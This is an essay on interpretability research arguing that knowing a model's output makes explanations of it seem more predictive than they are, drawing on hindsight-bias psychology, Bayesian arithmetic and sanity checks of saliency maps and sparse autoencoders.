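# Why knowing a model's output makes interpretability explanations look better than they are

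## Explanations of model behavior and what it means to test one

Interpretability is the study of why AI models produce the outputs they do. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the network continues text well. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so researchers can't look up the line of code behind a strange mistake. They have to find an explanation, usually starting from an output they have already seen. Someone who knows what the model did can easily fit an explanation to it and believe that explanation, even if it would not have helped anyone predict the output.

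In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) studied why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta publishes, picks 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model failed every time he used a question-and-answer format and succeeded every time he used a plainer one. He suspected that the formatting markers around the question were taking up capacity the model needed for the comparison, so he examined the model's internals. Llama processes text through 32 layers, each containing attention heads, which control how much each piece of text draws on the others. At layer 10, the markers accounted for 75.6 percent of the attention output in the failing format and 59.4 percent in the working one.

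The explanation was wrong even though the measurement was consistent with it. The error persisted when Sandoval varied the markers' share between 40 and 60 percent, so he concluded that the difference was a symptom of the error rather than its cause. Copying layer 10's attention output from a plain-format run into a failing run did correct the answer in all 1,000 trials, and copying any eight of the layer's sixteen even-numbered heads was enough.

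*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) instead traces this kind of error to tokenization, the splitting of text into units before the model processes it. The number 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9". On this account, the model compares the last pieces and ranks 9.11 higher because 11 is larger than 9. This explanation fits the 9.11 error but fails to predict Llama's answers to Sandoval's other test questions. It implies that Llama should also put 8.12 above 8.7, 7.85 above 7.9 and 3.25 above 3.4, but Llama got all three right in both formats.

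### Kinds of explanation

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many methods for explaining a model. Four kinds of explanation matter most for the question of prediction.

A feature attribution scores each part of an input by its importance to the output. The scores are usually shown as a heat map over the pixels of a photograph or as shading on the words of a text. Some methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each part, while others delete or alter parts and run the model again.

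Other explanations describe the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that splits those activations into many features, few of them active at once. The one Sandoval used for layer 10 has 32,768 features, with 50 active at a time. A person or another model then looks at the texts that activate each feature most and gives the feature a short label, such as "magnitude comparator". Single neurons can also be labeled, and *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) released machine-written descriptions of every neuron in the same Llama model.

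A circuit is a more ambitious claim, one that specifies particular components and the route by which they produce a behavior, as Sandoval does with his even-numbered heads. Researchers commonly test a circuit by patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another and checking how the output changes.

The last kind of explanation is a written rationale, an account in ordinary sentences. The target model (the model whose behavior needs explaining) may write one itself, either in reply to a question about its answer or as a chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering. A separate system can also write one from the target model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of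 text and another to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly require the text to be true, and the explanations make false claims about the model's input at a substantial rate. When the input was a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

### Plausible, faithful, predictive

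That chronicle is a small example of plausibility without faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what caused the target model's behavior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. They want explanatory faithfulness because behavioral faithfulness alone leaves room for what they call "just-so stories".

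Simulatability is a separate property that describes how well someone given the explanation can predict the target model's outputs. A faithful explanation may have very little simulatability. For example, a printout of all the model's weights describes the cause of every output exactly, but no reader could use it to predict a single answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers already have this complete low-level knowledge of neural networks and still do not understand them.

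An unfaithful explanation can also predict well, at least for a while. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron in it drives the choice of the masculine Spanish article "el". If the neuron detects doctors, the model assigns gender by profession, which is a bias; if it detects men, the model may be translating properly. Both explanations predict the neuron's activity perfectly on any sentence that resembles the training data. Only a sentence unlike that data, such as one about a female doctor or a male plumber, could show which is right. *Position* (2026), a paper urging researchers to study how models change during training, warns of an "illusion of understanding" when people check explanations only on the kind of data that produced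 them.

### Where knowledge of the output gets in

Outcome knowledge means already knowing what the target model did when judging an explanation of it. This knowledge can also influence earlier work by guiding the choice of what to inspect. Sandoval examined the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 because the model was notorious for getting it wrong. Of the five pairs of numbers he tried, Llama failed on two in the question-and-answer format. The repair at layer 10 worked every time for 9.8 and 9.11 and never for 10.9 and 10.11, so the evidence that it works comes from a single question.

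This kind of selection can also hide false alarms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at five conversations in which an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had replied in another language to an English prompt. In each, the explanations of the model's activations mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This is suggestive, but all five conversations contained a switch, so they cannot show how often the same signs appear when the model answers in English.

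The next step is to choose among candidate explanations. A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce*, the launch letter of a research lab that builds tools for inspecting models, described asking Llama how many r's are in "berry" and getting the answer zero. The lab's interface showed a cluster of active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, and "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama answered two.

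The explanation is appealing, and the suppression supports it more than the label alone would. To know how much more, researchers would have to suppress unrelated clusters and see how often that also fixes the count. The label alone is weak evidence because there are so many labels to choose from. Suppose 50 features are active, as in Sandoval's SAE, and each label has a one-in-twenty chance of seeming relevant to a known mistake by accident. If these accidents are independent, a researcher will find at least one relevant-looking label 92 percent of the time. Faithfulness doesn't settle which explanation to prefer either. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a "Rashomon problem", in which even faithful explanations of an already trained model can be arbitrary.

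Finally, someone has to judge the remaining explanation. A reader who knows the output asks whether the explanation makes it unsurprising, but the output has already stopped being surprising. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once it is known, which psychologists have measured in experiments since the 1970s. A reviewer who tries to imagine how useful the explanation would be to someone else faces a related problem, the curse of knowledge, which is the difficulty of setting aside one's own knowledge when estimating what a person without it would conclude.

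### How much an output supports an explanation

Probability theory shows what this misjudgment costs. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Hindsight bias*, states the principle for theories of any kind: the test is how much probability the theory assigned to the outcome that occurred. What counts is that probability relative to the probability under a rival explanation. Bayes' rule puts the two together:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(output | explanation) ÷ P(output | rival)

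Suppose a researcher starts with even odds between an explanation and one rival. The output had a probability of 0.55 under the explanation and 0.50 under the rival. The likelihood ratio is 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, so the odds move from 1:1 to 1.1:1 and belief in the explanation rises from 0.50 to 0.52. The researcher learned very little from the output because it was nearly as likely under the rival.

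Another reader sees the same output, feels in hindsight that the explanation made it almost inevitable, and puts its probability at 0.95. The ratio becomes 1.9 and belief rises to 0.66. After ten such outputs, each reader's ratio is raised to the tenth power, and the two readers end up far apart.

| Probability of each output under the explanation | Likelihood ratio | Belief after one output | Belief after ten |
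|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (correct) | 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 (in hindsight) | 1.9 | 0.66 | 0.998 |

The first reader still has serious doubts after ten outputs. The second is practically certain, on identical evidence.

This arithmetic assumes that the ten outputs are separate pieces of evidence. Sandoval's 1,000 trials of one question would not qualify, because he ran the model at temperature zero, where it takes its most probable next token each time, so repeating the run comes close to counting one observation 1,000 times. The arithmetic also assumes that hindsight raises the explanation's probability and leaves the rival's unchanged. A reader who inflated both in the same proportion would still get the right ratio. That seems unlikely when a paper presents only one explanation, as interpretability papers normally do, because the reader feels how well that explanation fits and never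 works out how well another would have fitted.

### Can known data support an explanation?

A reasonable objection is that it doesn't matter when evidence arrives. Astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's general relativity accounted for it, and physicists still treat it as strong support for the theory. Likewise, whether a probability of 0.55 is correct doesn't depend on when the researcher sees the output.

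Philosophers of science have long debated this as the problem of prediction versus accommodation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a prediction in the early literature was a consequence of a theory that had not been verified when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation was one that had. Some philosophers have held that only predictions support a theory. Others, including John Maynard Keynes, thought it made no difference whether the theory or the verification came first.

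Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, take a position in between, suggesting that accommodating known data is a defective method only when the researcher fails to guard against overfitting. A curve with enough adjustable parameters will pass through every point on a graph, including those misplaced by measurement error, and then miss the next point badly. Correctly predicting new data shows that a theory's author did not overfit.

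That seems right, and accepting it means granting much of the objection. Learning the output changes the researcher's estimate of the likelihood, though not the likelihood itself, and this is one problem with the 0.95. The other problem is that somebody chose the explanation because it fitted, so prior odds of 1:1 were generous. If the explanation came from a pool of twenty equally credible ones, its odds against the rest start at 1:19, and a likelihood ratio of 1.1 over each of them raises belief in it from 0.05 to about 0.055. In interpretability the pool can be enormous, because the researcher may pick the layer, the component, the label and the wording of the link to the output, with few of the safeguards Hitchcock and Sober have in mind. Karl Popper had a similar complaint about Freudian psychoanalysis; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought its explanations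 were flexible enough to fit any conceivable case.

An explanation devised to fit a known output can still gain support later, as in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' language-switching case. One of the English prompts that drew a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the word did not seem to be the trigger. The activations pointed to Russian before it appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They guessed that the training data contained foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and they later found such data. This does not prove that the data caused the switching, but it supports the explanation because the researchers made their guess before they knew whether such data existed, and they might have found none.

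It therefore matters that researchers report truthfully whether they predicted a result or explained it afterward. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who lies about having predicted her data. The philosopher Gardner, whom they quote, considers this close to fabricating results. They note that the natural reason to judge her so harshly is that she claims more support for her theory than she has. That reason would make no sense if explaining known data supported a theory as well as predicting new data does.

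### Prediction as a measurement

Machine-learning researchers call any output of a model a "prediction". Lee and colleagues distinguish this from the scientific sense, in which anyone who holds a hypothesis is committed to a claim about what will happen under stated conditions. Experiments on explanations use the scientific sense. The experimenters hide a model's output so that someone has to predict it.

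In forward simulation, a predictor, which can be a person or another language model, sees an input and predicts the target model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output on an edited version of the input. The predictor has outcome knowledge about the original input but not the edited one, so the explanation has to help it predict the new output.

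*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from computer code. Google's model Gemma-3-27B read a script containing a function, randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. One explanation is that the parameter names misled it, since "max" and "min" suggest a range. If so, renaming them "a" and "b" should remove the error. With the new names, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

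Karvonen and colleagues turn such experiments into test questions. Each question names an edit and a behavior, and the predictor estimates the probability that the edit changes how often the behavior occurs. They count the claim that it does as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved the rate by 15 or less. The false claims are plausible because each comes from an edit that an AI investigator thought promising enough to try. The investigator also writes an overall explanation of each behavior. Karvonen and colleagues find these explanations "often compelling" but don't use them as the answer key, because many are probably partly wrong.

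High accuracy on such questions does not yet show that an explanation helped. The predictor may have managed just as well from the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this about several of their own tests, on which a language model that simply read the full input would probably score well. The usual remedy is a comparison:

uplift = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

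If predictors are right 80 percent of the time with an explanation and 78 percent without it, the uplift is two percentage points, however persuasive they found the explanation. The same subtraction gives the uplift from a tool that reads the model's internals. This measure can still overrate an explanation that gives away the answer without describing how the model works, a fault called leakage. And a real uplift would be evidence that an explanation is useful for prediction, which is a weaker claim than that it is faithful. For example, the doctor reading and the male reading of Lee and colleagues' neuron would produce the same uplift until someone included a test sentence about a woman.

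## Psychology experiments on people who know the outcome

The reader who raised a probability from 0.55 to 0.95 was a made-up example to illustrate the arithmetic. Psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome shifts real people's estimates, and the shift is usually smaller than in that example but still large enough to matter.

In the classic experiment, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975), students at two Israeli universities read 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know about. These included the war that British forces in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two psychotherapy cases. Each account came with four possible outcomes. Some students estimated the probability of each outcome from the account alone. The others read the same account with an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes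 as the real one. Fischhoff randomly split these students into four groups, one for each outcome, so most of the extra sentences were false.

For the war, the average estimates of English-speaking students, 20 to a group, were as follows:

| Outcome | Estimate from students who read no outcome | Estimate from students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
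| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British did win, but the false reports raised estimates too. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events and groups of students. The estimate rose in every one, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Only 2.1 percent of the students who read an outcome gave it a probability of 100 percent.

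A shift of 10.8 points compounds over successive outputs. If hindsight raises the probability of each output under an explanation from 0.55 to 0.658, and the probability under the rival explanation stays at 0.50, belief in the first explanation after ten outputs is 0.94 when it should be 0.72.

Fischhoff also found that the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more people multiplied their estimate of its odds when told it had happened. Some of that pattern may be noise, because the increase would look large if a group happened to give a low estimate beforehand. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for interpretability, because the outputs that attract attention are often the surprising ones.

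Outcome knowledge also changed which facts seemed important. One line in the account of the war said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students rated the relevance of each fact on a seven-point scale. Their average rating for this one was 5.78 if they had read that the British won, 4.11 if they had read that the Gurkhas won, and 4.28 if they had read no outcome. A researcher who scans a list of active features for those that bear on a known mistake sorts facts in a similar way. For example, neurons for currency and Indian cities seem relevant to counting the r's in "berry" only once the researcher knows that the model miscounted.

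### Learning or bias?

Raising an estimate after learning what happened is sometimes justified. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars just like this one, two of them won by the Gurkhas. If the Gurkhas win a fifth war, the judge has reason to think their chances were better than 50 percent. In their review of research on hindsight bias, Roese and Vohs (2012) say that knowing the outcome is useful for current and future decisions but misleads people when they judge what someone could have known earlier.

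Fischhoff addressed this objection in his second experiment. He gave 80 other students the accounts with outcomes attached and asked them to answer as if they did not know what had happened. Legitimate learning should not have affected their answers. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher, on average, than those of students who had read no outcome. The difference between 9.2 and the original 10.8 could easily be chance. The uninformed students came from the first experiment, however, so Fischhoff did not randomly assign students to the two conditions.

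People misremember their own forecasts as well. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those for events they believed had not. The scientist in Douglas and Magnus's example lied about having predicted her data, but an honest scientist with no written record could make the same false claim.

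The effect also occurs with plain facts. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (Fischhoff, 1976), 120 volunteers answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. One group saw 25 questions with the correct answers marked and tried to respond as if they had not seen the answers. On 19 of the 25, they gave the correct answer a higher average probability than people who hadn't seen it.

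Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, ran three experiments in which people read about the design of a study. Some also learned its result, while others considered the result only as a possibility. Those who knew the result found it less surprising and thought that repeating the study was more likely to produce the same result. Someone reading an interpretability paper is in much the same position, because they see the model's output before the explanation.

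### Guessing what other people would know

A reviewer may instead ask whether an explanation would have helped somebody else, and Fischhoff tested this kind of judgment too. He asked 94 students to guess the estimates of other students who did not know the outcome. Those who had read an outcome themselves guessed an average of 8.7 points higher for that outcome than those who had not.

The term "curse of knowledge" comes from Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. They credited Robin Hogarth with suggesting it, according to Conversable Economist's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021). In their experiment, people who knew companies' actual earnings estimated the forecasts of people who didn't. The informed participants could not ignore what they knew, even when it was in their interest. This contradicted economists' common assumption that a better-informed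 person can work out what a less-informed one would think. Trading in a market reduced the error by about half. Reviewers of interpretability papers lack that correction, because nobody pays them for correctly guessing what an uninformed reader would have predicted.

The best-known demonstration is a game that Elizabeth Newton devised for her doctoral dissertation at Stanford in 1990. One person tapped the rhythm of a famous song on a table and another tried to name it. According to *Tappers and Listeners*, an online summary, the tappers expected listeners to succeed half the time, but the listeners succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners* gives the number of songs as 120, which would mean three correct guesses. These figures circulate mostly through retellings, and three successes are too few to give a precise rate. If the 120 attempts were independent,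 the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7 percent, which is still far below what the tappers expected. As they tapped, the tappers could hear a tune in their heads that the listeners could not hear.

### Patterns in pictures

Hindsight bias also appears in visual judgments, which heat maps require. Harley, Carlsen and Loftus (2004), in *The "Saw-It-All-Along" Effect*, showed people blurred photographs of celebrities that gradually became clear, and recorded when they recognized each face. Afterward, the participants either recalled how blurred the face had been at that point or predicted how blurred it would be when someone else recognized it. They overestimated how well someone seeing the pictures for the first time would do, and the error was greater for faces they had already seen earlier in the experiment.

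In *The Curse of Knowledge in Visual Data Communication*, Xiong, van Weelden and Franconeri (2019) used graphs of political polling. Participants first heard one of several background stories, each of which made a different pattern in the same data stand out. They then predicted what a viewer who had not heard the story would notice. Although they were told to ignore the story, they tended to predict that others would see the pattern it had highlighted.

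The reader of a feature attribution is in a similar situation. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "wolf" and the heat map is brightest around the ears and the snow. A reader who knows the label may see the ears as the obvious evidence. If the label had been "sled", the snow might have seemed just as obvious. Neither experiment used explanations of AI models, but the analogy is fairly close because in each case the picture stays the same and only the viewer's knowledge differs. Roese and Vohs warn that new technologies for visualizing data may unintentionally make hindsight bias worse.

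### Why the outcome comes to seem obvious

Roese and Vohs separate hindsight bias into three levels. The lowest is memory distortion ("I said it would happen"), as with the forecasts of Nixon's trips. The next is inevitability ("it had to happen"), a belief about the world. The highest is foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), a belief about one's own ability to predict. They acknowledge that evidence for separating the levels is still sparse. The distinction is still useful, because a researcher who avoids memory distortion by keeping perfect records of past predictions can still believe that a circuit made an output inevitable.

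Selective recall is part of the cause of hindsight bias. New information strengthens memories that agree with it and leaves conflicting ones inactive. Roese and Vohs cite an experiment by Louie (2005), who told some participants that a company's stock had risen and others that it had fallen. Participants mostly thought of things about the company that agreed with the result they had been told.

Hindsight bias may be a side effect of learning. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) asked people to estimate values for a set of objects, then showed them some true values. Participants' memories of their earlier estimates shifted toward the truth even for objects whose values they had not learned, as long as they had learned values for others of the same kind. Their new estimates also improved. If the same happens when people study AI models, a researcher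 who has seen a model's answers to many similar prompts could misjudge how predictable its next answer was, even without having seen it.

When people find an outcome easy to understand, they can also mistake that ease for a sign that it was likely all along. In Harley and colleagues' explanation of their blurred-face results, a familiar face is easier to make out, and the viewer attributes that ease to the picture.

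The cause that matters most for interpretability is sense-making, the effort to fit an outcome into a coherent account. Fischhoff suggested that people who know an outcome may reason backward from it to the earlier situation. He compared this to solving a maze from the exit, which can hide where someone starting at the entrance would have got lost. Researchers who trace a circuit often also work backward, from the output to the components that contributed to it.

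### A causal story makes it worse

According to Roese and Vohs, outcomes with a straightforward causal explanation produce more hindsight bias than ambiguous ones. A surprising outcome can also strengthen the bias, but only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. Roese and Vohs attribute this pattern to oversimplified ideas about cause and effect. Following Dawes (1993), they point out that people looking ahead can appreciate that many causes may lead to many outcomes, but when they look back from one known outcome, they tend to settle on one or a few causes and neglect chance.

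*Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) summarizes an experiment by Wong (1995) that isolates the effect of adding an explanation to a result. Participants read about 12 studies of teaching methods, with either the actual result of each study or its opposite, and with or without an explanation. The results seemed more obvious when they came with an explanation. Maguire and colleagues (2011) found that who supplies the explanation also matters. People told that someone had overslept on an important day were less surprised if they were given a plausible reason, such as a power outage that stopped the alarm, than if they had to think of one themselves.

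Anderson and colleagues (1980) had participants explain data suggesting either that risk-taking makes people better firefighters or that it makes them worse. The participants kept believing the conclusion they had explained even after learning that the data were fake.

An interpretability explanation has all the relevant features of the explanations in these experiments. It is causal, it usually comes from someone else, and it often makes sense of a surprising output. A clear and coherent explanation should therefore be especially likely to make an output seem predictable, whether or not the explanation is true.

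### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can overrate their understanding even when no known outcome is involved. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that laypeople rated their own knowledge lower after trying to explain how something works. Later research found the same with everyday objects such as bicycles.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people without technical training who were using AI explanations. The participants, 40 in a supervised study and 107 recruited online, acted as private lenders. They saw a spreadsheet-like table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's prediction of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had contributed to the prediction, according to SHAP, a widely used feature-attribution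 method. The model combined 100 decision trees, so the effect of one fact could depend on the others in ways the shading did not show. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested them on it.

Two of the causes that Chromik and colleagues discuss also apply to other kinds of explanation. People who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how the whole system works, which is a risk with any list of labeled neurons or features. People also form general theories from a few cases. It is easy to find a theory that fits 16 loans, but it may not hold for others.

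This is direct evidence about explanations of a model, but it isn't evidence of hindsight bias. The lenders saw the predictions next to the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their overconfidence came from knowing the outputs. The two errors probably reinforce each other. Someone who already feels that an output was predictable has little reason to check whether the explanation covers other cases.

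### How well the findings hold up

Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 papers on hindsight bias, from many countries and fields. A particular experiment may still fail to replicate, and attempts to repeat Fischhoff's have had mixed results.

Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated both classic designs, Fischhoff's second experiment (with 890 participants) and Slovic and Fischhoff's first (with 608). The usual measure of such an effect, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. It was 0.60 in the repeat of Fischhoff's experiment, conventionally a medium effect, and 0.40 in the repeat of Slovic and Fischhoff's, a small-to-medium one. At these sizes, the answers of informed and uninformed people overlap a great deal, but the averages clearly differ.

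Seda and colleagues (2025) also repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil, but found no significant difference between the groups. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, d was 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalog of replications, lists one successful and two failed replications of Fischhoff's study. The two failures may be the same study, since the catalog describes both as tests involving depressive symptoms and reports their results in almost identical words.

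Munnich and colleagues ran experiments that bear more directly on explanations. They recruited 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students, who read about four studies, including one on television and language delay in young children. One group did not know the results, a second learned them, and a third also learned a plausible explanation for them. The researchers expected the second group to find the results less surprising and more likely to replicate than the first group did, and the third group to find them even less surprising and even more likely to replicate.

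The results did not show this. Among the online workers, the groups differed reliably in surprise for only one of the four studies, and in their expectations about replication for none. Among the students, surprise did not differ reliably for any study, and those who received an explanation even reported slightly more surprise, on average, than those who did not know the result. The students' expectations about replication differed for one study, where those who knew only the result were the most confident, at 3.19 on a five-point scale, against 2.78 for those who also had an explanation and 2.64 for those who had neither.

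Munnich and colleagues suspect that their procedure removed the bias they were looking for, because before rating anything, every participant had to explain how the study could have produced a different result. The participants who did not know the result also had to explain in writing why it might occur. This may have made it seem more likely to them too, which could also have removed the bias. The groups were also small. In any one study, a simple comparison between two groups would detect a d of 0.40 only about 40 percent of the time with about 37 people in each group, and a little more than half the time with 55. These null results are a reason to doubt that explanations always increase the bias, but they are much weaker evidence that hindsight bias is absent when people judge research.

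Taken with the larger replications, they suggest that the effect is real but depends on the task, so readers of an explanation will not necessarily each gain 10.8 points of false confidence.

### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't prevent it. In his 1976 experiments, Fischhoff urged some people to consider their judgments more carefully and told others about the bias and how to avoid it. Neither step had any appreciable effect. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), his retrospective, reaches the same conclusion about warnings. In experiments with blurred faces, Harley and colleagues also told people to avoid the bias, without success.

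Critics have often blamed the experiments for the biases they find, arguing for instance that participants would do better with more at stake. In *Prejudices about Bias*, Fischhoff (1985) reports a review of published attempts to correct such supposed flaws in studies of hindsight bias and overconfidence, none of which had consistently improved people's judgments. The market experiments of Camerer and colleagues are a partial exception, since they reduced the bias by about half.

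Thinking about how things could have turned out differently is more promising. Slovic and Fischhoff found that hindsight bias shrank, but did not disappear, when they asked people who knew a result to explain how the study might have produced the opposite one. A year earlier, Fischhoff had suggested asking "Had I been told the opposite would I have believed it?", though he had no evidence at the time that this helped.

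The test is easy to apply to the case of 9.8 and 9.11. Sandoval found that formatting markers took up more of layer 10's attention output in the format where Llama failed. If they had taken up less, a researcher could have argued that the model attended too little to the markers that show where the question begins and ends. If both explanations sound reasonable, the measurement would have been little help in predicting which format would fail.

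Thinking more about alternative outcomes is not necessarily better. Sanna and colleagues (2002, also described by Munnich and colleagues) asked people for thoughts about an alternative outcome of the British–Gurkha war. People who had to produce two thoughts came to see the alternative as more likely, while those who had to produce ten came to see it as less likely, apparently because they found the task so hard. Hirt and colleagues (2004) found that alternatives helped when they were easy to imagine, such as a different strong basketball team winning its division, and when participants enjoyed thinking things through. A reviewer may therefore do better to consider one or two serious rivals to an explanation than to compile a long list of remote ones.

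All these remedies try to correct the judgment of someone who already knows the outcome. Withholding the outcome until after the judgment makes that correction unnecessary. Fischhoff's 1985 paper gives the encouraging example of American weather forecasters. They state a probability of rain, soon learn whether it rained, and have employers who reward them for being candid about what they don't know. When they say 70 percent, it rains about 70 percent of the time.

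### From students to interpretability researchers

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers, so the claim that outcome knowledge has the same effect on interpretability researchers is an inference. None of the experiments described here showed a model's outputs to only a random half of a group of researchers and compared how the two halves judged the same explanations.

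Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, make the connection by argument, drawing on Karl Weick, an organizational theorist who studied how people make sense of surprising events. Weick held that people understand events by looking back on them, and that they settle for an account plausible enough to get on with their work. Kaur and colleagues infer that people given a plausible explanation of a model's prediction won't be inclined to search for a more accurate one, and that an explanation does harm if it arrives before people have had a chance to reflect on the model and its predictions. For a medical system, they suggest showing doctors similar cases in which the model reached a different diagnosis, and having each member of a team review the case alone first. These proposals are sensible, and the first resembles the exercise of considering the opposite. But the theory behind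 them comes from studies of human organizations, and Kaur and colleagues illustrate it with invented examples rather than experiments on explanations.

Researchers might do better than students because they know their models well and can test an explanation by intervening on the model, as Sandoval did. They can also often measure how probable an output was by running the model many times on suitable prompts. The students could not rerun the war of 1814, and Fischhoff conceded that nobody can say what the correct probability of a British victory was.

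Expertise does not seem to prevent hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs list medical diagnosis and auditing among the fields where researchers have found it. Chromik and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the visualizations from interpretability tools at face value and failed to use them to uncover problems. Experts may also be better than students at thinking of plausible explanations, which strengthen the bias. Interpretability researchers can check their explanations in ways that historians can't, but this helps only if they do it before deciding that an explanation is right.

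## Convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can test an explanation method without human subjects by running it on both a trained network and one whose weights are still random, which has learned nothing from data. If the explanations of the random network are just as convincing, then a convincing explanation of the trained network is no evidence that the method has found anything the network learned.

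*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares such cases to a 2009 neuroscience experiment. The experimenters put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. Similarly, one of 50 feature labels will probably seem relevant to any given mistake.

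### Heat maps that outlast the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied the control to heat maps over images. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random ones in stages, from the output end back to the input, and drew new maps as they went. The maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM did not change even when the whole network was random. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed.

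For Integrated Gradients, another popular method, the correlation between the original and new pixel scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the explanation, because the method multiplies its scores by the pixel values, so the picture stays visible whatever the network does.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images. The network memorized the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop's map of a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit as important.

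Some of these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that uses no trained model. An outline of a wolf includes the ears, so a viewer who knows that the classifier answered "wolf" can easily mistake the outline for the classifier's reason. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias here, but they compared maps rather than viewers, so they did not measure how much more convincing a map becomes when the viewer knows the label.

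Attention diagrams, which link each word to the words it draws on, have a similar weakness. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) shuffled the vectors that represent the words and found that the diagrams still looked linguistically structured.

### Readable features in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of the originals. They trained SAEs on both the trained and the random models. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per SAE, then used the label to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature.

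In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, though the gap between them was wider in the smaller models. But the scores fell close to chance when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so that a word never had the same representation twice.

This score already tests prediction, since the labeling model must predict where a feature is active without seeing the answer. Random networks score well because their features tend to be simple, responding to one word or a few. A label such as "the word *river*" can be true of a feature in a random network and predict its activity well. But the label doesn't show what training added, and predicting when a feature is active is a different task from predicting what the model will write.

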